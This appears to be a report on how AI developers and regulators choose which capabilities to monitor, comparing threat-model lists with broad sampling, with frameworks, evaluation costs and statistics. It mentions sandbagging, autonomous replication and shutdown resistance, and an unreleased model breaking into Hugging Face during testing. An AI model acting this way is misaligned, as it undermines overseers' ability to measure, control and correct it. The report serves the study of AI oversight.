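# Choosing domains for AI monitoring by threat model or by broad coverage

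## What AI monitoring measures and why domains must be chosen

AI monitoring is the repeated measurement of what AI systems can do, so that people notice a dangerous new ability early enough to respond. AI developers monitor their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups monitor them from outside. All of them have limited money, staff and time, so they measure some abilities closely, others lightly and most not at all. A monitored domain is an area of ability that one of these organizations measures repeatedly.

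There are two broad ways to choose the domains. One starts from threat models, which are explicit accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, including who would act, what steps they would take, and what the AI would contribute. This approach concentrates on a few hazards, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (an AI system copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running), and the automation of AI research. The other approach, broad sampling, measures many abilities without a threat model for each, in the hope of catching dangers that nobody foresaw.

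### Capability evaluations

The basic tool in both approaches is the capability evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models (the most capable of their time), defines evaluations in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain". An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and scores the results. The tasks may be exam questions or long assignments that the model works through as an agent, using tools such as a command line. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around the model that controls its tools, memory and retries. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that anyone can rerun on a new model.

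A high score is fairly good evidence of an ability, provided the answers did not leak into the training data. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused the task on safety grounds, been given a poor prompt, or underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* therefore treats scores as lower bounds in most cases. A determined user with better tools or extra training data can often get more out of a model than a standard test does.

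Evaluations differ greatly in depth. The Forum describes three common types of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer already judged safe, and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill whose absence, in the view of experts, now holds attackers back. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
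- A threat simulation plays through a long stretch of an attack scenario with harmless stand-ins, for instance by asking novices to carry out laboratory work with and without an AI model. The Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model.

### From evaluation to monitoring

An evaluation describes one model on one date, and it becomes monitoring when the evaluator repeats it on successive models under conditions stable enough for comparison. According to the Forum, some developers already do this while a model is still in training. They track benchmark scores, or how well the model predicts scientific text, and look for a sharp departure from the pattern of earlier generations. If they see one, they test more thoroughly. Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, but SecureBio points out that evaluators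 can keep the record continuous by running both the old test and its harder successor on some of the same models.

Monitoring is meant to provide early warning, because safeguards are slow to build. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates that the filters developers recently added against weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months. A monitor therefore has to know when to start building a safeguard as well as when it must be working. If a study confirming the danger takes two months and building the safeguard then takes six, the first sign has to appear at least eight months before models reach the capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which the developer has agreed in advance to respond. METR advises starting work on safeguards before a study shows that they are needed.

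### What an evaluation costs

Automated tests are cheap to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 in model provider fees to run one agent through a suite of benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, general assistance and customer service. The strongest models cost more to test. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) paid about $2,200 to run Claude Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, more than for any model it had tested before.

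A deep evaluation is costly, expert-led testing of a single domain. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for one such evaluation. Over eight weeks, these novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About half could use frontier language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million by METR's account and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. The trial directly tested one threat model, in which AI enables a novice to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

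For the cost of the trial, a monitor could run agents through Ndzomga's suite almost 2,400 times. This comparison favors benchmarks because it leaves out the cost of creating them, which SecureBio puts at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so one of them cost more than the trial. Benchmarks are still cheaper to repeat. An evaluator can rerun one on next month's model for a small fraction of what it cost to create, whereas a new trial needs new participants and another two months in the laboratory.

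Staffing may limit large trials more than money does. METR says the main obstacle to running more of them is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage a large trial's operations. It proposes roughly two trials a year. At that rate, with one threat model per trial, a monitor with ten threat models would need five years to test each one once, and by then the earliest results would describe AI systems that were long obsolete. More teams would shorten the cycle if enough skilled people could be hired.

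Running cheap tests in every domain would not replace trials, as Active Site's results show. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet only 4 of the 77 novices with AI access completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Even so, the novices got far less help than most experts had expected from the benchmark scores alone.

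Evaluators also cannot count on automated testing to stay cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmarking has become more expensive overall, even as the price of a given level of AI performance falls, because people now want larger models that reason at greater length. Artificial Analysis (September 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than its predecessor because it generated more text, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by three quarters.

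Shorter tests save some of the expense. Ndzomga dropped 44 to 70% of the tasks from several agent benchmarks, keeping those of medium difficulty, and the ranking of agents barely changed. Predictions of their full scores were much less reliable. Their accuracy, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 when Ndzomga withheld one agent at a time to 0.54 when he withheld a random fifth of them. Shorter tests therefore suit a leaderboard better than they suit monitoring for a capability threshold, which is an absolute level rather than a place in a ranking.

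### Jagged progress

Monitors have to choose which domains to measure because AI abilities advance at different speeds, a pattern known as jagged progress, and no single domain can stand for all the others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a current example from Google. Frontier AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, yet several leading models give the wrong number when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Mathematics results alone would therefore be a poor guide to these models' visual perception. On a set of 544 such elementary prompts, the five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when scoring required consistent success across closely related prompts.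 Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

METR observes, however, that benchmark scores in different domains appear highly correlated, and the Forum recommends tests of mathematics, science and general problem-solving partly because they predict performance in specialised fields. A general score therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of ability in an unmeasured domain. But the Forum also warns that two models can score similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for a particular risk. The number of domains that need separate measurement depends largely on how often this happens.

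### Three kinds of ignorance

A monitor can have a good threat model and still not know how close current systems are to posing the threat. This was the case in biology before the Active Site trial. Experts and practised forecasters knew which danger and which quantity mattered, but they predicted that 27% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Targeted measurement, which tests a stated threat model, provides this missing knowledge, while broad sampling gives little more than a rough hint.

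A monitor may also leave a threat off its list even though someone has already described it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Google DeepMind's policy covered harmful manipulation and NVIDIA's covered persuasion, but the versions it compared from Anthropic and OpenAI listed neither. Such an omission may be deliberate or an oversight. Either way, the monitor can reconsider it by reading other people's threat models, and can begin targeted measurement once it adds the threat to its list. Until then, broad sampling may still reveal the relevant ability if some of the sampled tasks happen to require it.

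No one can design a test for a threat that no one has thought of, so the first sign of one has to come from broad sampling or from a study of something else. The Forum accepts a version of this point, noting that general-knowledge benchmarks can detect jumps in performance that specialised ones miss.

Broad sampling also has blind spots, because someone still chooses the pool of possible tasks, called the sampling frame. If no task in that pool exercises an ability, the evaluation will miss it. The main index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is wide by current standards, with nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and every model tested under the same conditions. But it is primarily text-based and in English, and the firm measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Even when a score jumps,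 someone must still work out what a malicious user, or the model itself, could do with the new ability.

Unlisted and undescribed threats are both unmodeled to the monitor, which has no threat model for either when the capability appears. However, an afternoon's reading may be enough to find an unlisted threat, while years of sampling may never find an undescribed one.

### Breadth, depth and the scale between the two approaches

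Breadth is the number of domains a monitor covers, and depth is the strength of its evidence within each one. The choice between threat models and broad sampling concerns how domains are selected, which is a separate question from depth. A multiple-choice virology test is targeted but shallow. Artificial Analysis' index includes simulated business projects that span several weeks and thousands of files, a fairly demanding test that doesn't target any hazard. In practice, targeted programmes tend to be deep and broad ones shallow, because few budgets can cover both breadth and depth.

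Monitoring can range from fully targeted measurement, which would put all its resources into a single hazard, to fully broad sampling, which would draw tasks from the widest practical range without naming any hazards. Real programmes fall somewhere between, and their position is easy to misread. Many developers, for example, run general reasoning benchmarks first and save their specialised tests for models near the frontier. A surprising score usually leads to deeper tests for hazards already on the list rather than a search for new ones, so this approach is less broad than it looks.

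SecureBio's proposal for biology is also near the targeted end. It would use a few large laboratory trials to establish what benchmark scores mean in practice, then rerun the benchmarks on each new model. This could make it much cheaper to keep deep knowledge of one domain up to date. Monitoring would become broader only if the money saved went to tasks chosen without a particular hazard in mind.

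## How threat models become a list of monitored domains

Most frontier developers choose which domains to monitor by starting with an outcome severe enough to prepare for. They describe how someone could cause it with a model's help, identify the step where that help would matter most, and build an evaluation for that step. They also decide in advance which result would require them to act. The companies publish their conclusions in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required when a model acquires them.

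OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this reasoning in enough detail to follow from start to finish. OpenAI issued the first version in December 2023, and this is the second. Biological weapons are a good example of how the reasoning works.

### From a biological attack to a capability threshold

The procedure starts with a severe outcome. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack with a contagious pathogen could cause that much harm.

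The company then needs to identify a causal pathway from the model to the outcome. In the pathway behind OpenAI's first biological threshold, terrorists without state backing use a model to make a known biological agent. OpenAI's evaluations divide the terrorists' work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Failure at any stage could stop the attack, so a model adds the most danger at the stages where attackers would otherwise fail.

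OpenAI's description of the category suggests that this bottleneck is expertise, especially in the laboratory. Someone with basic technical training can read published papers but may not be able to work out why an experiment failed, whereas an experienced scientist often can. A model that troubleshoots well could stand in for the scientist, though Active Site's trial gave some reason to doubt this for models from mid-2025.

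OpenAI uses two kinds of evaluation to find out whether a model removes the bottleneck. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests that it runs on every covered model before deployment. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may be dangerous. Its "deep dives" include laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI weighs a high automated score together with other evidence because the score is only a proxy for the danger.

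OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous one instead of with the fixed 2021 baseline, small improvements could add up to a large danger without any of them counting as meaningful.

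The same threat model can support different thresholds. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) also rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. OpenAI dropped that condition in the 2025 version.

The last step is the response, which depends on the threshold crossed. At High, OpenAI must have strong security and safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, reviews the test results and can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or call for a deep dive. The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse its decision.

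In practice, the hardest step has been deciding from test results whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained why it was rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy after two and a half years. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests don't establish that the risk is high either, which leaves the models in what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

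Both companies have dealt with the problem by acting when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic switched on its stricter biological safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, describes the same precaution. This works while safeguards are affordable. Anthropic says the cost has been reasonable so far but may not stay so for more capable models, where one company might be unable to build some protections alone. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

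### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives five criteria for deciding which capabilities should go through this procedure:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches OpenAI's definition of severe.
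- Net new: nobody could already produce the outcome at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker, using tools from 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and testing at every covered deployment. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability that falls short but could still contribute to severe harm may become a "Research Category". For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and ways to measure the capabilities, and to review the findings periodically.

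OpenAI hasn't published how it judged each capability against each criterion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the risk management organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for not explaining why the excluded categories fail the criteria. But OpenAI's comments on four of the cases give a fair idea of how the criteria work.

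Cybersecurity is the clearest case for tracking. Skilled labour now limits how many serious attacks anyone can mount, and a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities by itself would remove that limit. Evaluators can measure this ability by giving models systems to attack. The harm could be severe if the targets were military or industrial, and a successful attack can do its damage immediately. Automation on this scale was not available in 2021. OpenAI also raises a concern outside the five criteria. A model that could act on its own for long periods and break through OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

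OpenAI has since applied the cyber threshold. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company had paused some reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

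Autonomous replication is a research category. OpenAI describes it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources well enough to cause severe harm without relying on any of the tracked capabilities. In 2023 it was part of a tracked category called model autonomy. The 2025 version of the framework split up that category and kept only self-improvement on the tracked list, because OpenAI judged that the threat models for the rest were not yet mature enough. Autonomous replication fell short on the first two criteria because OpenAI had a general idea of the danger but did not think it could specify the pathway well enough to measure it rigorously. OpenAI says it may make autonomous replication a tracked category if the research matures.

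OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to its research list in 2025 for other reasons. A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe, but OpenAI points out that the necessary expertise is largely classified, so nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. That requirement is a reason to think the danger is smaller, because it limits how much a model could contribute, whereas classification only limits what OpenAI can measure.

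In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The 2023 version had tracked it up to a Critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It planned to handle them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not cite weak persuasive ability as the reason for the removal, so an improvement in that ability would not by itself reverse the decision.

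A threat that nobody has modeled cannot meet these criteria, however dangerous it is. Suppose a new AI model has an ability that could lead to catastrophe by a route nobody has considered. The ability is not plausible in OpenAI's sense, because nobody can identify the causal pathway. It isn't measurable, because nobody can build an evaluation that closely tracks a harm they haven't described. It doesn't meet the severity criterion either, because that also requires a plausible threat model. The ability would not become a research category, since OpenAI would first have to recognise that it could cause harm.

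This exclusion follows from the tracked list's purpose. A threshold that can stop a model's development needs a definite test, and no company could sensibly stop work over a danger it was unable to describe. The criteria are reasonable for imposing demanding obligations but much less suitable for deciding what to monitor, because they exclude the threats that the people doing the monitoring know least about.

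### The lists in force in late 2026

OpenAI now has two overlapping lists of risk categories, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its Frontier Governance Framework. The latter is its published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. It has four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

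Persuasion is thus back on an OpenAI list under another name, although the company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may address such risks better than evaluations before release. Most of its levels for loss of control are also exploratory. A domain can therefore be on a list without a settled threshold or even a test the company considers useful.

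The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The capability thresholds appear in the recommendations, where they mark the points at which developers should strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic intends the policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and handles additional regulatory requirements in separate documents.

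The company also publishes regular reports on how its models' capabilities, the threat models and its safeguards fit together. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a threat model of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and updated thresholds for two other dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. The company has had to revise these thresholds repeatedly. According to the change log in an earlier edition of the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), it had to clarify in April what it meant by AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic meant the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, but readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat model better.

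Google DeepMind's framework is the broadest of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined. It was the only one to cover all four domains they suggest: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also treated instrumental reasoning as part of the loss-of-control problem. The company sets "critical capability levels" by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the capabilities a model would need to follow them. The current version, 3.1, also includes "tracked capability levels".

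Unlike these company policies, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks, which match the four categories in OpenAI's governance framework. They must also run a process for identifying any other systemic risks that could arise from their models. That process begins with broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, rather than with a list of capabilities.

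| Framework | Main domains | Provision for threats outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Tracked: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. Research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological | Periodic review of categories; review of the framework at least once a year |
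| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | General risk assessment, limited to foreseeable and material risks; yearly assessment of the framework |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 and Risk Report (July and August 2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, automation of AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings | An argument in the Risk Report that its threat modeling is sufficient |
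| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, instrumental reasoning | No explicit process in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | A duty to identify further systemic risks |

The lists are very similar, but this is weak evidence that they are complete, because the companies did not write them independently. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. If the first companies to write a framework overlooked a threat, the others could easily have missed it too.

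The EU's duty to look further has not yet led OpenAI to add a fifth category to its published list. OpenAI says it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks, drawing on its own research, outside experts and government agencies. But its framework covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which leaves little room for threats that nobody has foreseen. The company might still discover such a threat through its incident plan, which takes reports from employees, users, regulators and the press as well as automated monitoring, but usually only after something had gone wrong.

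### What happened to the search for unknown risks

OpenAI once promised to search for threats outside its list of tracked risk categories. Its 2023 framework called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of five main elements, alongside evaluations and safety baselines. The Preparedness team had to monitor for unknown risks, make the case for adding new categories, and include this work in a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board.

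OpenAI's plan named two methods, following research developments and watching for misuse of its models, neither of which is broad sampling. Following research is a good way to find threats that outsiders have already described. Monitoring misuse can reveal an entirely new threat, but only after a user has discovered it and started to exploit it. But the plan did assign the work to a particular team and require monthly reports on it.

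Version 2 has no such workstream. Its log of twelve key changes includes the removal of persuasion and a lower priority for safety drills, but doesn't mention the end of the search for unknown unknowns. Part of that work may continue under the broader risk assessment that OpenAI uses to choose its categories. OpenAI also reviews those categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. But version 2 doesn't make anyone responsible for finding risks that are on neither the tracked nor the research list, or require a monthly report.

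The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team that had this job, the Preparedness team, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would need to go beyond its current framework again, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated it. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023, so it had the right domain but misjudged how capable the model was. The changes it announced fit that diagnosis, since they strengthen monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and do not include a new search for unlisted threats.

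Other companies have promised no more than OpenAI. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on identifying previously unknown risks. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, suggest that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones, but none of the twelve describes a process designed to discover new categories of risk.

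In most areas, a company could improve a great deal by adopting its rivals' provisions. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Here the best provision scores only 10%, so there is almost nothing to adopt. The low marks also show that SaferAI did not regard OpenAI's research categories as a way of finding unknown risks, even though it gave OpenAI the highest score of any company for risk identification overall.

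The study measures companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks and gave no credit for practices described elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, had published work on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether the company still did it. A company can also make a commitment and fail to honour it. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. The scores are good evidence that no company had committed to searching for unknown threats, but much weaker evidence that none was doing so.

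### The dispute over unlisted threats

The most direct criticism of this approach comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible group would avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and take precautions against those it can't yet detect. After reviewing five companies' frameworks, they conclude that most attempt the first task, some gesture at the second, and the third is largely absent. The paper is not an official MIRI position.

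Collman and colleagues do not accept poor understanding of a threat as a reason for a company to leave it out. Anthropic's March 2025 policy made no commitments on highly persuasive models because the company thought the capability was not sufficiently understood. The same policy required the company to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues consider persuasion an obvious counterexample. They would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated level, but in their view a lack of understanding is not evidence of how large the risk is.

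OpenAI moved autonomous replication off its tracked list because the threat models were immature. Cohere rejected autonomy, nuclear and radiological risks because it thought the methods used to study them were immature. These decisions have a practical justification, since a badly specified threshold could trigger costly safeguards unnecessarily or give false reassurance. But they also support the critics' claim that the frameworks favour well-understood threats. The best-understood dangers are not necessarily the largest, so a monitor that spends its whole budget on them may be guided more by the quality of the available tests than by the size of the risk.

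The critics want each company to estimate the total risk from its work, including risks it has not identified, and to stop if the total is too high. This goes well beyond asking for a longer list. They accept that part of the estimate would be a guess, but argue that mature industries publish such numbers and refine them. An honest estimate would show how much uncertainty a company is tolerating. It would be less useful for planning evaluations, because an estimate of the risk from unknown sources does not show which capabilities to test next.

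Anthropic's August Risk Report partly makes the kind of argument they ask for. One of the eight claims in its case on misalignment is that its threat modeling is sufficient, and it separately assesses the chance that Anthropic's models have severe misalignment that the company has failed to detect. This is broader than a list of thresholds. But misalignment is a known threat even when it goes undetected, so an argument about it offers little protection against a different kind of threat.

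OpenAI's documents come closest to a reply in their case for research categories and regular review. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of version 2, presents the research categories as a way to keep pace with emerging capabilities. Collman and colleagues' criticism does not account for these categories because it addressed the 2023 version, which lacked them. The categories improve on leaving immature threats out. Sandbagging, for instance, has no tracked threshold of its own, but OpenAI commits to studying it and to using cautious estimates of a model's ability if it cannot overcome the problem.

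Research categories are therefore a reasonable way to handle threats that someone has described but nobody can yet measure. Periodic review lets the company reconsider and add threats it had left off its list, if the evidence reaches the reviewers. Neither gives the company a way to discover a threat that no one has described. Yearly review is also slow. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, and at that rate about 26 would appear between one review and the next. OpenAI can review its categories sooner if it learns something significant, but someone has to notice it first, and since 2025 the framework has not assigned anyone to look.

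## The case for concentrating on named hazards

The argument for monitoring a short list of hazards, with nobody assigned to look beyond it, is that this is a sensible use of a limited budget. This argument depends on four claims: most of the expected harm comes from a few domains, a test result is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it, testers must work in depth to find out what a model can really do, and thinly spread tests cannot detect change.

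### Where the expected harm lies

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If expected harm varies greatly between domains, a monitor can cover most of the danger by watching only the worst few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected deaths from AI in five domains are 1,000, 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 a year. The two worst domains account for 99% of the total. A monitor that divided its budget equally would spend three fifths of it on the other three domains, which account for the remaining 1%.

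Differences this large are plausible. Most abilities that AI developers improve, such as translation or chess, have no obvious route to mass casualties. Among those that do, the likelihood of causing mass casualties can still vary enormously. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives assessors a likelihood scale that runs from about even odds to less than one in a trillion.

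However, the monitor has only estimates of the harm in each domain, and these omit threats that nobody has modelled. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers usually base threat scenarios on historical data and on experts' analysis of projected capabilities, which probably favours attacks that resemble past ones. Some of the apparent concentration of harm may therefore arise because people have studied some threats more than others.

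Even if the estimates are right, they describe the total danger in each domain rather than the benefit of one more test. After ten good biology tests, an eleventh may reveal less than the first test in a neglected domain, even though biology is more dangerous. Concentrated harm is a good reason to give a few domains most of the budget, but not all of it.

### Results that lead to action

Conservation scientists have had a similar argument about monitoring wildlife. In *Monitoring for conservation*, Nichols and Williams (2006) distinguish targeted monitoring, which tests stated hypotheses about how a population will respond to management, from surveillance monitoring, which has no such hypotheses and often tracks many species over large areas. Surveillance monitoring is the counterpart of broad sampling, and Nichols and Williams consider many such programmes an inefficient use of scarce funds.

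Their favourite example is the management of mallard hunting in North America. Since 1995, managers have used four models of the duck population. Two assume that hunting adds to natural deaths, and two assume that it mostly replaces them. Within each pair, one model assumes that crowding reduces breeding more strongly than the other does. Each model began with a weight of 25%. Every spring, a survey counts the ducks and the wetlands, and the managers compare the count with each model's prediction from the year before. They give more weight to the models that predicted well, then use all four to choose among several sets of hunting rules, so every number from the survey is used in a decision.

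In surveillance, the monitor usually waits for a statistically significant decline in a species, then either acts or studies the cause. Nichols and Williams object that the wait can last years, during which the species may come much closer to extinction. Monitoring through the wait and then studying the cause can easily cost more than a programme designed around possible remedies from the start. Nichols and Williams also argue against programmes built solely to notice unanticipated problems, because conservationists already know of more problems than they can pay to solve, and because they doubt that anyone knows how to design such a programme.

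A capability threshold with safeguards attached is AI's counterpart to the hunting rules. A developer whose model crosses OpenAI's High threshold in biology knows what it must do before release. But if broad sampling showed that a model had become much better at reading engineering drawings, the developer would have no agreed response to follow.

But some responses don't require a threat model. A company can delay a release, restrict access or ask specialists to investigate. According to the Forum, developers may decide in advance that a certain rise in performance will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from a dangerous level. A broad sampling programme could adopt the same rule. The argument from action therefore supports attaching a response to every alarm more strongly than it supports giving up the search for unexpected problems.

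The comparison with conservation also has limits. Nichols and Williams could cite a long backlog of known problems. AI monitors have a backlog too, but the systems they study change within months, so a larger share of their future problems may be ones nobody has listed yet.

### Depth and elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Good elicitation is specific to the threat. The Forum advises evaluators to estimate the relevant attackers' skills and resources and to put in comparable effort. When a model fails, evaluators also have to work out whether the same obstacle would stop every attacker or only some. Elicitation methods keep improving after a model's release, so the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time.

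A small team cannot do all this in fifty domains. Low scores in most of them would be weak evidence of safety, yet the team would rely on them for reassurance. Testing in depth has already proved useful in cybersecurity, where specialised tests in 2026 revealed dangerous abilities.

Testing in depth is much less useful if the evaluators have chosen the wrong thing to test. The Forum gives the example of devising new biological threats, which experts regard as a bottleneck. A model that fails a test of this skill may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models, one with good ideas and the other able to carry them out, although each would fail the test alone. Testing a single model more thoroughly for the same skill would not reveal either danger.

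A version of the model that rarely refuses, or a good agent scaffold, is useful in almost every domain, but expert judgement is harder to share. Depth is most necessary when a monitor wants to rule out a dangerous ability, since even a shallow test can reveal an ability if the model passes it.

### What a thin test can detect

A numerical example can illustrate the fourth claim. Suppose a monitor can run 1,000 pass/fail tasks on an old model and 1,000 on a new one to find the domains in which the new one is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. On that assumption, a pass rate *p* measured on *n* tasks has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The difference between two models' pass rates includes the chance error of both.

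The monitor must also choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% significance level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means catching a real difference four times in five. The smallest difference the monitor can reliably detect is then about

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The table applies this to models with a pass rate of about 50%.

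| Domains | Tasks per domain | Smallest detectable difference | Chance of at least one false alarm | Highest plausible pass rate if the model fails every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 points | 5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 250 | 13 points | 19% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 44 points | 92% | 16% |

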